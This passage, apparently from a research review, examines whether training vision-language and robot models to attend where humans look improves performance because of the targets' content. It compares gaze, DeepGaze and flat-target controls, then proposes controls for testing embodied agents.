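The human targets had some effect on grounding. For HINT, the correlation between the model's sensitivity and the human scores was 0.102 with human targets and −0.005 with irrelevant ones. But even with human targets, the most influential region was among the three most relevant in only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers.

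Better grounding may still help despite this result. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such evaluations hide the benefit because many training and test examples lack the visual information needed to answer. In one dataset, a common way of matching objects to questions marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. If the correct targets are this noisy, wrong ones may work equally well only because the correct ones provide so little useful information.

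### Robot policies trained on human gaze

Recent robot studies use similar losses, with targets based on where people look. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used a network that predicts human gaze from video to make targets for π0. The loss trains attention from a summary of the instruction to the image patches. With this loss, the ten most attended patches covered 51% of the predicted gaze instead of 19%, and success on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 85.9% to 95.5%.

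Pani and Yang also trained two control versions. One used targets from DeepGaze, a gaze predictor that works on single images, and succeeded in 86.3% of episodes. The other used a flat target that spread attention equally over all patches, and succeeded in 57.1%. They conclude that only structured gaze helps.

The DeepGaze result supports this better than the flat target does. Let $S$ be the success rate with each kind of target. The gain from the loss then splits into a part that a control target also produces and a part that depends on having the right target:

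$$S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{none}}) + (S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{control}})$$

Irrelevant targets produce 7.9 points of HINT's 8.1-point gain, so only 0.2 points depend on the content of the targets. For π0, gaze targets produce a gain of 9.6 points. DeepGaze targets produce only 0.4 points, 9.2 fewer than the gaze targets. A flat target lowers the score by 28.8 points, presumably by preventing the model from concentrating on anything, so the gaze targets score 38.4 points above it, four times their whole gain. The comparison with a flat target can't show whether a sharp spot in the wrong place would have helped as much as the gaze did.

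More than four fifths of the gain came from two of the ten tasks. In one of them, where the bowl stood next to the plate, the flat target also raised success, from 50.0% to 70.7%. At least in that task, part of the benefit may come from regularization.

Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) take the targets in *GazeAct* from the recorded gaze of people operating a real robot. The loss raised π0.5's average success on 18 tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%, and they report that real gaze works better than generic ways of shaping attention. This makes it more likely that the content of the targets matters for robot arms, but it doesn't establish that the policy uses its instruction through the trained attention.

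*ActGaze* (2026) takes its attention targets from the policy's own behavior instead of human labels. It alters parts of the image, measures how the actions change, and trains the model to attend to the parts that affect them. Without this supervision, the predicted gaze became nearly uniform. Such targets should make the map more faithful, but the policy may change during later training, so the finished policy still needs a separate test.

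### Controls for an embodied study

Suppose an experimenter trains a household agent to attend to the current sub-instruction, and its success rate rises. The experimenter needs three controls to show that the agent succeeds because it acts on those words.

**Shuffled targets.** The experimenter trains a second agent with the same loss but the wrong labels. If it improves as much as the first, the content of the labels didn't matter. If it does worse, the result is harder to interpret. *VLAFlow* (2026) uses a different auxiliary loss, which trains a robot model to predict a description of each action, and shuffles the descriptions within each training batch. Performance on several unfamiliar tests fell markedly, but *VLAFlow* points out that shuffled descriptions also give the model contradictory supervision.

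The wrong labels should therefore be as sharp and as easy to learn as the right ones. They could train attention on the sub-instruction before the current one, or use the timing from another episode with the same number of sub-instructions. With the other episode's timing, attention would still move forward through the text, but at the wrong moments. If this worked as well as the correct timing, the benefit would come from the forward movement alone.

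Each version also needs several training runs. Two runs of Li and colleagues' token-only design, trained the same way, succeeded in 212 and 196 of 240 trials. Only the first was significantly better than plain imitation, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

The experimenter has to check whether the instruction reaches the action without passing through the trained attention. In a household agent, the encoder is the obvious place to look because it mixes words across sub-instructions. Encoding each sub-instruction separately would prevent this mixing. The experimenter could then keep the images and text the same and move the attention from "pick up the mug" to "turn to the coffee maker". If the agent turns, the attention controls the action. If it still picks up the mug, it is using another source, such as the image or its memory of earlier steps.

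Pani and Yang replaced "pick" with words such as "grab" and "lift", and the policy trained on gaze still did better than the baseline, by 89.9% to 79.1%. Swapping in synonyms tests only robustness to rephrasing, so this result isn't enough to show that the trained attention explains the action better.

*Gaze Prompts* (2026) made a more informative swap. It kept the scene the same and changed which of two bowls, red or yellow, the robot should stack. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two image attention maps was 0.047 for ordinary π0, 0.068 for a version trained with a gaze loss, and 0.117 for a version that also receives a crosshair at the predicted gaze point. The loss therefore made attention respond somewhat more to the words. Connecting this to behavior would also require recording which bowl the arm goes to after each swap.

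When words and attention can be changed separately, the most informative trials make them conflict. Li and colleagues did this by giving the token the new instruction and the expert the old words. An equivalent test of a word-attention loss would be to give the agent the instruction "turn left at the sofa, then turn right at the lamp" and force its attention onto "right" while it stands at the sofa.
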